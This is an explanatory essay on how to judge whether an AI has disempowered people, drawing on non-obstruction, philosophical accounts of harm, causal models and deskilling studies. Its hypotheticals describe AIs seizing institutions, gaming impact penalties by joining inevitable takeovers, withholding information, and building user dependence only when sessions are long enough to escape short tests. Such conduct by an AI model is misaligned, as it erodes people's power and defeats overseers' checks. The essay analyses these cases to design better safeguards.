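Turner calls an AI non-obstructive if switching it on makes no goal in a chosen set harder to achieve than it would be with the AI off. Turner acknowledged that this gives an awkward result when another, unfriendly AI is about to arrive and kill everyone. People could then achieve almost nothing with the AI being judged switched off, so it would leave them no worse off, and count as non-obstructive, even if it killed everyone itself. Turner answered that the definition concerns an AI's actual effects, not its intentions.

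Joe Collman, another AI alignment researcher, argued in a reply that this kind of trouble is the normal case. If people leave one AI off, they will probably build something else very powerful and may give it the wrong goal. In the future without the AI, people would then do extremely well on a few goals and badly on most others.

Collman's example is a society that hastily remakes the world as a utopia for lovers of 1980s hairstyles and later regrets it. If 1980s hair is one of the goals in the set, a non-obstructive AI would have to preserve that outcome, even if it could have helped people reach an outcome they would prefer on reflection. It might have to make the 1980s utopia irreversible before people could change their minds.

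Turner accepted that the off world looks like this if people respond to leaving one AI off by switching on another that destroys the world. But he called that a silly baseline for this kind of analysis, because he had in mind what people could achieve by their own efforts. Collman replied that a world where people have only their own efforts is hard to define. Removing one system is conceptually simple, even if the result is hard to calculate, but it is harder to define the removal of every powerful optimizer, meaning anything that can steer the world strongly toward a goal, because people who kept improving their own biology and their connections with one another might become one. Collman added that designers who want people to keep a moderate level of ability across many goals should specify that level directly instead of deriving it from a convoluted hypothetical.

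Collman also described how the meaning of "off" could shift over time. Suppose developers build an AI to be non-obstructive compared with a world that has no powerful optimizers. The AI lets someone else build a second AI that serves a few narrow goals, since people remain above the baseline. The second AI then makes its results impossible for humans to reverse. If the developers then check for non-obstruction again, the world with the original AI off contains those results. The original AI must now defend them or shut down, even if it could have reversed them.

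Turner suggested limiting the comparison to a short period, a year in the original proposal and a month in a later comment. If the AI were off, people could still do a month's worth of things before the unfriendly AI arrived, so an AI that killed everyone today would count as obstructive.

The short period does not help if the unfriendly AI would arrive tomorrow. It also misses slow losses. An AI that gave people an excellent month and left them helpless a year later would pass a one-month test. In the freight and grid example, a month would be too short to show the rivals advancing or the operators losing their skills. This is a bigger problem for someone judging gradual disempowerment than for Turner, who did not mean non-obstruction as a rule for an AI to follow.

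### Two AIs that are each sufficient

Removing one AI at a time also fails when several AIs do the same damage. Suppose two AIs, A and B, independently take control of a society's institutions at the same moment. Either takeover alone would cut human power from 65 to 10, and both together also leave it at 10.

| Missing from the reference world | Human power there | Actual power (10) minus reference |
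|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 | 0 |
| B only | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 65 | −55 |

If only A or only B had existed, people would still have lost everything to it. By the inaction baseline, neither AI has disempowered anyone, although together they have taken 55 points from people.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) distinguishes it from *preemption*, in which one cause takes effect and prevents another from doing so. In the paper's example, a lender turns Alice down because of her gender, and so never runs the credit check she would have failed. The but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, fails in both kinds of case. An AI that kills everyone just before a rival would have done so is another example of preemption.

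Researchers who study groups of AI agents face the same difficulty. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) considers three agents who all vote to kill a cat. None of them could have saved it alone, so none is responsible in the counterfactual sense. When agents act one after another, the paper's method can instead assign responsibility to whichever agent removed the last chance of a harmless outcome. This would identify A if A had moved first, but it identifies nobody when A and B act at the same time.

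Someone can also exploit the gap by spreading a harmful act across redundant agents, which can reduce each agent's measured effect to almost nothing. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating harm done by systems of many AI agents, calls this "laundering". It proposes a score that compares the harm investigators could remove by dismantling the whole group with the harm they could remove one agent at a time. The score is near 1 when no single agent is decisive, as with A and B, and zero or below when each agent could have prevented the harm, as in a production line where every worker has to pass the item along. A high score exposes the laundering but does not divide the harm among the agents, so it does not settle whether A, considered alone, has disempowered anyone.

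### The difference-making account of harm

Philosophers have debated cases with the same structure for decades, usually using examples that involve gunmen rather than AIs. Most of the debate concerns the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On this account, as Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for someone if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. If we replace people's well-being with their power, this becomes the inaction baseline applied to a single event.

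The account is attractive because it ties harm to making a difference. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, give the standard counterexample. X and Y independently shoot Z at the same moment, and Z would still have died if only one of them had fired. The account therefore implies that neither shooting harmed Z. Carlson and colleagues find it more intuitive that each did.

A defender could describe the outcome more precisely. Perhaps A locked the parliament's computers and B locked the courts', so without A the takeover would have gone slightly differently. Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, accepts that such detail may show each event was a cause. It does not show either was a harm, because the victim would have been just as badly off in the slightly different version.

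### What the two AIs do together

In his 1984 book chapter *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even when the single act makes no difference. Neil Feit later developed this into a principle about events. In its basic form, a group of events harms someone if it is the smallest group such that the person would have been better off had none of them occurred.

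By this principle, A and B together disempowered people, because human power would have been 65 if neither had taken over. The word "smallest" excludes bystanders. Human power would also have been 65 if A, B and a weather-forecasting AI had all been removed, but removing A and B is enough to get that result, so the weather AI has no part in the harm.

Petersson objects that the group makes no difference either. In this case, A and B would each have gone ahead without the other. So if they had not both taken over, one of them still would have, and human power would still be 10. The group principle yields 65 only if the comparison is with a more distant world where neither acts. Petersson concludes that philosophers must give up either the group principle or the idea that harming someone requires making a difference.

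This objection is weaker against a judge who openly chooses a reference world. Such a judge can say that the comparison is with a world where neither AI took over, and nobody will confuse it with a world where only one did. But the judge can't claim that this is what would have happened otherwise, and needs another reason for choosing it, for example that a regulator could have stopped both AIs with one decision.

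The principle also becomes harder to state in more complicated cases. Suppose three AIs take over, any two would have been enough, and one alone would have had no effect. The smallest harmful groups are the three pairs, so the basic principle does not count all three AIs together as harmful. Feit therefore added that a group made up of harmful groups is harmful too.

Carlson and colleagues show that this addition leads to a contradiction. Their example is a man who takes two painkillers when one would have cured his headache without giving him heartburn. Suppose, similarly, that people would have 50 units of power with neither of two AIs, 60 with either one alone, and 55 with both. Each AI is harmful, since people would have 60 without it. By Feit's addition, the pair is also harmful. But people would have only 50 without the pair, so the pair is beneficial too. Carlson and colleagues take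 it as a basic truth that nothing can be both harmful and beneficial overall to the same person.

They also doubt that group harm captures what people want to say about the two gunmen, which is that each harmed the victim. The same objection applies to A and B. A regulator who knows that A and B together disempowered people still doesn't know whether A by itself did, and may have authority over only A.

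In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew his earlier claim that moral theory needs to appeal to what a group does together. He now held that when each gunman's shot makes no difference, the two act wrongly together, judged by the actual consequences, but neither does so individually. He thought blame should depend instead on what each person intended and tried to do, so two men who each meant to kill could both deserve the blame of a murderer.

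Parfit also pointed out that people rarely know for certain what others will do. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that B will take over. If A takes over, it lowers expected human power by 5.5 points, which is 10 percent of 55. If A estimates its effects before acting, it would therefore still receive a penalty. But the penalty shrinks as A becomes more certain that B will take over, which gives A less reason to hold back.

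Collusion is easier to handle, because if the gunmen agreed in advance that both would shoot, and neither would have shot without the agreement, each made a difference by agreeing. Similarly, two developers who each deploy an AI only because the other has promised to do so could both be responsible for the takeover, even if neither AI's conduct makes a difference during the takeover itself.

### Holding the other AI's conduct fixed

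Computer scientists have tried to repair the difference-making account with causal models, which are sets of equations stating how each fact depends on others. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the harm of an action as:

harm = the expected value, given what actually happened, of max(U(y\*) − U(y), 0)

Here y is the actual outcome, y\* is the outcome if the agent had taken a chosen default action instead, and U is how well off the person is in each. Gains do not cancel losses. For example, suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Four in five patients survive under either treatment, but only the second kills anyone who would have recovered without it. Its expected harm is 0.1 (half of the 20 percent), and the first treatment's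 is zero.

If the default action is doing nothing, this measure finds no harm in the case of A and B, because human power would be 10 whether or not A acted. Richens and colleagues also offer a path-specific measure for cases where one agent's action affects another's. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. To find the direct harm of Alice's theft, they imagine that Alice does not steal the clubs but keep Eve's actual behavior the same, so Eve does not steal them either. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

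Now suppose that A takes control an hour before B would have, when B's attack is already under way, so B takes nothing. If we hold fixed the fact that B took nothing, human power without A would be 65, so A did 55 points of direct harm. By the same reasoning, an AI does direct harm if it kills everyone just before a rival would have. The rival killed nobody, and if we hold that fixed, everyone would have lived without the first AI. Unlike Turner's short period, this method gives that result even if the rival would have acted only a minute later.

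But the path-specific measure does not help when A and B act at the same moment. B actually took control, so holding B's conduct fixed leaves human power at 10 with or without A.

Direct harm can also be the wrong measure. Richens and colleagues compare two stories with the same causal structure. In one, a thief takes a dollar from Bob, which stops a more skilled thief from taking two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. They judge the theft by its direct harm but the shooting by its total harm, because Alice shot Bob in order to prevent the torture.

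The freight and grid AI could fit either story. Suppose it kept its rivals out by taking over both networks, and the takeover caused the whole difference between 65 and 50. Its total effect is then a benefit of 10 points compared with staying idle, but its direct harm, with the rivals still held back, is 15 points. By the reasoning about the thief and the shooting, which figure matters depends on whether the AI took over in order to hold its rivals back, and an AI's reasons can be hard to establish.

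### Adding a default level of power

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that Richens and colleagues give no principled way to choose which paths to include, which lets whoever builds the model tailor the result. Their own definition relies on an established theory of causation by Halpern. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

1. The person's actual utility is below a default level, d.
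2. Taking this action, and not some alternative, caused the actual outcome instead of a better one.

To test for a cause, they change the action, hold any chosen set of other facts at their actual values, and see whether the outcome changes. A cause must also have no unnecessary parts. In one of their examples, a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp when nearby rebels are about to kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, but the rebels did not actually kill them. With that fact held fixed, the refugees would have survived without the bombing, so the drone harmed them.

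When A and B take over at the same moment, changing A's conduct alone leaves human power at 10, whatever else stays fixed, and changing B's alone isn't enough either. Changing both raises it to 65. The cause is therefore the conduct of the pair, and each AI is what Beckers and colleagues call "part of a cause". If the default level is above 10, the pair has harmed people. The table compares this verdict with those of the other accounts, both for simultaneous takeovers and for the version where A acts an hour earlier.

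| Account | Who did harm if A and B acted together? | Who did harm if A acted an hour earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparative account | Neither | Neither |
| Smallest harmful group | The pair | The pair |
| Richens and colleagues, total harm | Neither | Neither |
| Richens and colleagues, direct harm | Neither | A |
| Beckers and colleagues | The pair | A |

Only the definition by Beckers and colleagues implies harm in both versions without attributing to B a loss that B arrived too late to cause.

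The default level, d, reflects what people are entitled to expect. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a customer who decides not to tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters rely on tips, the default includes the tip, so the customer has harmed the waiter. In a country where nobody expects tips, the customer has only failed to provide a benefit. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for choosing the default, and regard it as an advantage that their definition shows exactly where people disagree.

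Fixed standards of disempowerment, such as the one Kulveit and colleagues use, could be more useful if they served as default levels. A fixed standard alone does not show whether an AI is to blame, but as a default level it would be combined with a test of causation.

The definition also accounts for the claim that rivals would have done worse. Beckers and colleagues call a harm *strict* only if the alternative would not have led to a worse outcome. In their example, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. The swerve harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, so the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and let him steer around the obstacle. If the model includes that option, the harm is strict.

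If the default is 60, the freight and grid AI that took over the networks to keep its rivals out is in the same position as the manufacturer. It harmed people, because they would have had 65 if the rivals had been held back without a takeover. The harm was not strict, because they would have had 40 if the AI had done nothing. But if the AI could have held its rivals back without taking over the networks, the harm was strict. The dispute would then be about which options the AI had, and its developer would probably know more about those than anyone else.

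In a reply added to a later version of their paper, Richens and colleagues object that the default level hides harms that someone else repairs. If Alice steals money from Bob and Eve replaces it, Bob is back at his default, and the theft counts as harmless. Similarly, if one AI took 20 points of human power and another restored them, the first AI's action would count as harmless under a default of 60. It would count as harmful under a higher default, but that default would have to depend on how much power the AI took.

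They also argue that allowing any fact to be held fixed leads to false accusations. In their example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. But if we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, the rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. An AI that failed to stop a takeover could face the same accusation even if every attempt to stop it would have failed.

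Another approach drops the counterfactual comparison. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, holds that an event harms someone if it causes them to be worse off than before. Zhou does not commit to a theory of causation and relies on common sense instead. If both takeovers count as causes by that standard, each AI harmed people, a verdict many people find natural. Over ten years, however, comparing people's situation with how it was before means using the starting-state baseline again, and a decline that an AI slowed but did not prevent can look much like one it caused.

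### Penalizing participation instead of the result

An outside judge can most simply handle A and B by reporting all the figures, which are 10 if only one of them is removed and 65 if both are. But an AI's objective has to turn these figures into a penalty, and different ways of doing that lead to different behavior.

If the objective compares the actual world with one where only A is idle, A can join any takeover that would happen anyway without being penalized. It would also have a reason to make sure that another AI was ready to do the same damage, since that would reduce its own penalty to zero. If the objective instead compares human power with a fixed baseline of 65, A has a reason to stop B by force.

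A penalty based on group harm would avoid both problems. A would be penalized for the 55 points only if it belonged to the smallest group that took them. It would belong to that group if it took over alongside B, but if it stayed out, the group would be B alone and A would receive no penalty. A would therefore have a reason not to take part and no reason to attack B. Human power would still fall to 10 if B went ahead, but if both AIs had this objective and a large enough penalty, neither would take over.

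The rule is harsher when no single AI does much. Suppose a hundred AIs each make a small share of a society's decisions, and people lose control once any sixty of them are running. Each AI belongs to some group of sixty that would be enough to cause the loss of control. If each received the full penalty, developers would have a reason to withdraw all hundred, even though people could safely keep fifty-nine.

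## Comparing when people have come to depend on the AI

The freight and grid AI adds 30 points under the switch-off baseline, because human power would fall from 50 to 20 if the operators turned it off today. A minister deciding whether to turn it off needs this figure, since people would have to cope with the skills they have now. But the figure is a poor guide to whether the AI has disempowered anyone, because the AI appears more useful as people forget how to run the networks. An AI that had reduced human power to 25 would still appear to add 20 points if turning it off would reduce human power to 5.

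The comparison also depends on how long the AI has been off. If retired operators came back to train successors, human power might recover from 20 to 35 within five years, and the AI's apparent contribution would shrink from 30 points to 15.

### Which people are in the reference world

After an AI is switched off, people have to manage without it. A judge can imagine them as they are now, with the skills they had at deployment, or with all of the AI's knowledge. For example, human power after a switch-off might be 45 if people had their skills from deployment ten years ago, and 70 if they had the AI's knowledge.

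| People in the reference world | Human power after a switch-off | Actual power (50) minus reference |
|---|---|---|
| As they are now | 20 | +30 |
| With the skills they had at deployment | 45 | +5 |
| With everything the AI knows | 70 | −20 |

The AI appears to add 30 points, but 25 of those reflect skills that people have lost since deployment. If people could still run the networks as well as they once did, the AI would add only 5. The −20, which comes from a comparison with well-informed people, suits a judge who suspects the AI of keeping people ignorant, although people that well informed have never existed.

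### A model of growing reliance

Oberman's baseline is people as they were at deployment, in a model of one person and an AI that can only give advice. A person can come to depend on such an AI, even though it seems safe because they can always ignore it. Someone who finds that an assistant's driving directions are usually right may stop checking them. A year later, that person can't work out the route alone, even though their goals haven't changed and no single direction did any harm.

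In the model, a person follows the advice a fraction ε (epsilon) of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This reliance changes from one round to the next:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) · εₜ + η · (1 − εₜ)

Here η (eta) is how strongly the AI's latest message builds reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η, and a plain answer can have an η of 0. δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − εₜ slows the growth as reliance approaches 1. If every message has an η of 0.1 and reliance doesn't fade, it goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and approaches 1. With a δ of 0.05, it levels off at η/(η + δ), or two thirds.

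Oberman defines a person's power as what they can guarantee whatever the AI advises:

W(x, ε) = the value of the person's best plan, from state x, if the AI sends the messages that are worst for that plan

Each goal the person might have has one such value, and together these values make up the person's power. The plan covers only the occasions when the person does not follow the advice, so it can't depend on what the messages contain. The worst case matters even if the AI never brings it about. Oberman takes this idea from the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, whether or not that person ever does.

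On this definition, relying more on the AI never increases what a person can guarantee for any goal, and usually reduces it. The proof assumes that the AI can recommend anything the person could have done alone. This assumption is realistic for a chatbot that can write any text.

### Dividing up the loss

To measure disempowerment, Oberman compares the person's present situation with what they could have attained at the start:

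disempowerment = V(alone, at the start) − the expected value of V(with the AI, now)

The first term is what the person could attain at deployment with no adviser. The second is what they can attain now, given their current reliance on the AI and the advice it actually gives. Both use the goals the person had at the start. The first term never changes, so the AI can't improve its score by making the person more helpless.

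The total is the sum of two losses minus a credit:

- Displacement is how much less the person could attain alone from the present state of the world than from the original one.
- The lost guarantee is the gap between what the person could attain alone from the present state and what they can guarantee at their current level of reliance.
- The credit for help is how much more the person attains with the AI's actual advice than with the worst advice it could give.

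Suppose someone could have attained 60 alone at the start and could attain 50 alone from where they are now. Relying on the AI as much as they do now, they can guarantee only 20, but its advice is good enough that they get 45. Displacement is 10 (60 − 50), the lost guarantee is 30 (50 − 20), and the credit is 25 (45 − 20). The disempowerment is 10 + 30 − 25 = 15, which is also 60 − 45.

A judge learns more from the three parts than from their total, which can be zero even when a person has become dangerously dependent on the AI. Oberman describes an adviser that always recommends what the person was going to do anyway. The person gets everything they would have gotten alone, so the total is zero. But if they follow the advice 90 percent of the time, they can guarantee only a tenth of that, and they could not resist if the adviser changed its behavior.

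Fixing the reference at the start also brings back a weakness of the starting-state baseline. If a drought ruins a farmer's land, the farmer can attain less alone than before, and this counts as displacement even if the adviser never mentioned farming.

### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

Oberman uses the model to examine a safety check that sounds strict. An inspector certifies before deployment that the person's reliance is low, then confirms at every later step that the AI's message has not shifted the person's behavior by more than their current reliance.

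No message can fail this check, because someone who follows advice 10 percent of the time can't have more than 10 percent of their behavior shifted by it, and once their reliance has grown to 90 percent, a shift of 90 percent passes too. Oberman proves that for any certified level of reliance below 1, and any loss short of the maximum, there is a deployment in which every message passes and the guaranteed loss still exceeds that amount. As with the AI that took 3 percent of human power each year, every check starts from a level that earlier steps have already changed.

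Whether an AI would build reliance depends on its reward. In the model, the reward is the user's approval, and users who rely on the AI more also approve of it more. In each round, the AI can give either its best answer or a slightly worse one that builds reliance. The worse answer loses some approval immediately but gains a little in every later round, so it increases total approval only if the relationship lasts long enough.

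In Oberman's example, reliance starts at zero and doesn't fade within a session. A reliance-building message in the first round lowers approval by 0.1 units in that round and raises it by 0.01 in every round after that. Each later round counts for 5 percent less than the one before. In a session of fifteen rounds, the fourteen later gains total about 0.097, less than the initial loss. In a session of sixteen rounds, they total about 0.102. The AI's best strategy is therefore never to build reliance in fifteen-round sessions, but to build it in sixteen-round ones. A developer who tested the AI only in short sessions would not see it build reliance.

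In a relationship with no fixed end, the AI builds reliance up to a certain level and then stops. That level is higher when the AI gives more weight to future rounds. In a version where reliance grows faster, the level is about 0.89 if each round counts for 10 percent less than the last, and about 0.99 if each counts for 1 percent less.

A cap on reliance, enforced from outside the conversation, limits how much of the guarantee is lost. Resetting the relationship every few rounds removes the AI's incentive to build reliance, if the sessions are short enough. Neither safeguard undoes displacement. Suppose a cap holds reliance at 5 percent, and the AI keeps recommending a step that would ruin the person permanently. After fifty rounds, there is a 92 percent chance that the person has taken it.

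### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission for judging dependence is that unaided skill decays. Oberman treats the person's own ability as fixed, so someone who stopped following the advice would do as well as they did on the first day. A driver who has used directions for ten years would probably do worse. Resetting the relationship would end the driver's habit of obeying but would not restore their sense of direction. Oberman acknowledges that this decay would add a loss that neither safeguard limits, and that it can happen even if the AI has no bad incentive. Leaving out decay also makes the formula understate the disempowerment of people whose skills have faded, because it counts abilities they no longer have.

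Oberman calls the model's single number for reliance a caricature, since people trust an adviser more on some subjects than on others. Reliance also grows whether or not the advice is good. The person either obeys a message or ignores it, and never uses it to make a better plan, as a driver might after guessing from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead. The AI in the model can't change what the person wants. The model also has only one person and one adviser, so its results don't extend to a whole society, where the officials enforcing a cap on reliance might depend on AI themselves.

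### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that experienced professionals lose skill by using AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, a random schedule determined which days the AI was on.

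The study covered 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. It compared the three months before their centers introduced the AI with the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each center after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
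| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

A hospital that compared days with the AI on and days with it off would conclude that the AI raised detection by 2.9 percentage points. But detection with the AI on was 3.1 points lower than in the months before anyone used it. Either difference could be due to chance, though the 6-point fall in unassisted detection probably was not (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points).

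An earlier pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials found that AI raised detection by 8.1 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of this gain may have come from worse performance in the comparison groups, whose doctors were also using AI on other patients. If so, those trials had the same fault as the switch-off baseline.

The study can't establish that the AI caused the fall, because it didn't randomly assign patients to the before and after periods. The later patients were slightly younger, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022. Detection rates fell most at the centers where they had started highest, which could have happened by chance alone. Much of the decline also came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The rate for the fourteen male doctors fell from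 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be chance.

Later work has not confirmed the result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before using the AI, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the two periods without AI.

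However, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the two studies tested different things. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. If they are right, an AI would look more necessary in a switch-off comparison made on the first day than in one made a year later. Their study is also limited, because some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase, and doctors may have improved with time regardless of the AI.

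A three-year study at a single center in Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), also found that detection without AI did not decline after the center began using AI. By October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, had found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues, who ran that study, have described it as a way to generate hypotheses.

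Even when people really have lost a skill, they may not have lost power. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may stop practicing what the AI does well and focus elsewhere, for example on inspecting parts of the bowel that are easy to miss. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. Those records would give a judge two of the three figures in the Polish table, but the third, performance before the AI arrived, is available only if somebody measured it at the time.

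### Learning less without forgetting anything

Experiments on beginners show a different kind of loss. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people a series of fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could consult an AI chatbot until the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. People who had lost the AI solved 57 percent of those three problems, compared with 74 percent for people who never had it.

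Part of this gap came from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, which removed weak solvers from the group without AI but kept those in the AI group who had copied its answers. In a second experiment with 585 people, they excluded people based on a test at the start instead, and the gap shrank to 71 percent for the AI group and 77 percent for the group without it. Most of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and these people solved 65 percent. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so these two kinds of users may have differed in other ways.

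In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested 124 people on logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could get hints from a simulated AI in exchange for a small penalty. They measured how many objects people placed correctly per minute. Between the first and last phases, both without AI, this rate rose by 1.95 among people who never had access to hints, 1.66 among those who faced a higher penalty for hints and 1.32 among those who faced a lower one. The evidence for these differences is weak. Larger gains were associated with spending more of the time working alone, but not with asking for fewer hints.

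Performance with the AI was also a misleading guide to what people could do without it. When Wu and colleagues predicted final scores from performance in the middle phase, the predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for people who hadn't.

The group with cheap hints got better at the puzzles, so a judge who compared them with their earlier selves would find no loss. Only the comparison with people who had no AI suggests that they learned less than they could have. Over ten years, this missed learning could matter more than forgetting. Someone who was a child when the freight and grid AI took over has no operating skills to lose. If people in the reference world are given only "the skills they had at deployment", the comparison leaves out everything this person would have learned since. The inaction baseline includes that learning, because people in that world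 keep training operators.

### How competent the reference people should be

Researchers can measure what people do without AI in colonoscopy and fractions. Turner's non-obstruction test requires the same information for every goal in a chosen set, and takes it from pol(P), the policy people would follow if P were their goal.

Joe Collman objected that people can do their best and still fail catastrophically. If pol(P) assumes that people always pursue their goals well, the test gives real people no protection. An AI could arrange the world so that people would prosper if they acted skillfully but be ruined by any mistake. The AI would still pass, because the calculation assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Collman compared this to leaving people on a knife-edge between chasms and then blaming them for falling.

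Turner argued that an AI could easily help people with opposite goals, for example by giving them a lot of money and shutting itself off. Collman replied that even this works only for competent people. Suppose one group wants to make some quantity as low as possible, but their software has a bug that drops minus signs, so it pushes the quantity up. The money then makes things worse for them. A warning about the bug would help them much more, but it might slow down people with the opposite goal, and the test forbids any loss to those people.

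To stop an AI from hiding information, Collman suggested changing the people in the reference world. The AI would have to leave people at least as well off, for each goal, as they would be with the AI off and everything it knows in their own heads:

V(P; on, pol(P), π) ≥ V(P; off, pol(P, given the AI's knowledge), π)

Collman's version of the test would help people who don't yet know which of two goals, P or Q, is really theirs. Suppose their current plan would achieve 100 percent of what is possible for Q but only 40 percent for P, and the AI knows of another plan that would achieve 99 percent for Q and 95 percent for P. The original test discourages the AI from telling them. In Collman's version, the people in the reference world already know about the better plan and would choose it. The AI would therefore pass if it told people about the plan but fail if it kept quiet, because P would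 stay at 40 percent, far below the reference level of 95 percent.

Collman later doubted this version as well. It is safe to assume that people know everything the AI knows only if they do, and that is a demanding assumption when the AI is switched off. If the AI also uses these well-informed people to predict what will happen while it is on, the knife-edge returns. If it uses them only in the reference world, the standard may be too high for any AI to meet. The freight and grid AI, for example, would have to raise human power from 50 to 70 just to avoid counting as harmful.

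Turner replied that non-obstruction explains why people would want an AI they can correct, but isn't a method for building one, just as Kepler's laws aren't a method for getting to the moon. If people pursue their goals badly enough, even a perfectly correctable AI won't bring good results, but Turner thought that real people are reasonably good at pursuing the goals that matter here.

That answer defends the concept, but a regulator using it as a test still has to specify how competent people are in each world. In the actual world, the regulator should count only what people can really do, including their mistakes. In the reference world, people should have the skills they would have had without the AI, including those they would have learned since deployment. If the regulator gave them today's faded skills instead, the damage the AI did to those skills would count as evidence that people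 need it.

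## Estimating a world that did not happen

In a gridworld, a program can produce the reference world by copying. For the inaction baseline, it saves a copy of the gridworld at deployment and runs it with an idle agent for as many steps as the original. For the stepwise baseline, it copies the gridworld just before the latest action and runs the copy for one step with the no-op. The comparison is exact if the model of the gridworld is exact. Nobody can copy a society, so the figure of 40 for a world where the freight and grid AI stayed idle can only be an estimate.

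### Giving both worlds the same luck

Even a perfect simulator can mislead when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose the society had an even chance of a severe drought during the AI's ten years, and the figures of 50 and 40 are averages over the cases with and without a drought.

| | Human power with a drought | Human power without one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI running | 46 | 54 | 50 |
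| AI idle | 36 | 44 | 40 |

The AI adds 10 points whatever the weather. But if the actual world has a drought and the simulated reference world doesn't, the AI appears to add only 2 points (46 − 44). If only the reference world has a drought, the AI appears to add 18 (54 − 36). Using the average of 40 as the reference reduces the error, but the AI still appears to add 6 points in a dry decade and 14 in a wet one. These errors would cancel out over many decades, but a judge has only one decade of data.

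A simulator can remove the error by fixing the *random seed*. Simulated chance comes from a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so two runs can have the same drought in the same year. A designer can then test for interference one seed at a time, separating the runs where a visitor knocks over a vase from those where the visitor leaves it alone.

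Fixing the seed takes some care even in a simulator. If the AI's first delivery uses up a random number, every later event gets the number after the one it would otherwise have gotten, and the weather changes even though the delivery has no effect on weather. Programmers can avoid this by giving each source of chance its own sequence of random numbers.

Chance events in the real world can't be repeated by reusing a random seed, as they can in a simulation. A judge can copy some of them from the record, for example by assuming that an earthquake would have happened whether or not the AI was running. Richens and colleagues' formula for harm does this in theory by averaging over what might have happened given what actually happened. But it needs a causal model of how each fact depends on the others, and nobody has one for a whole society. Some chance events also left no record. In the inaction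 baseline, for example, students pass or fail exams at a training college that voters have in fact closed, so there are no results to copy.

### When every action changes everything

Copying the actual weather assumes that the AI didn't affect it, which is almost certainly false over ten years. Weather is chaotic, so tiny disturbances grow until they change everything in detail, and a single train stirs up enough air to start the process. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for any definition of low impact. A measure that compares worlds in full detail counts differences nobody cares about, such as the atoms that make up the US president being slightly to the left of where they would have been.

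Lindner and colleagues explain that if every action leads to a world quite unlike the baseline, every action receives a large penalty and the AI becomes passive. Suppose that routing a train scores 0.9 out of 1 for deviation and a harmful shortcut scores 1. The AI will route a train worth 5 points of task reward only if the penalty's weight is below about 5.6, but at any such weight it will also take a harmful shortcut worth 6 points. A weight high enough to prevent the shortcut therefore also stops the AI from routing the train. Lindner and colleagues add that the problem matters only for actions the AI needs all the time, such as moving. Discouraging a robot from firing a weapon it carries would do little harm.

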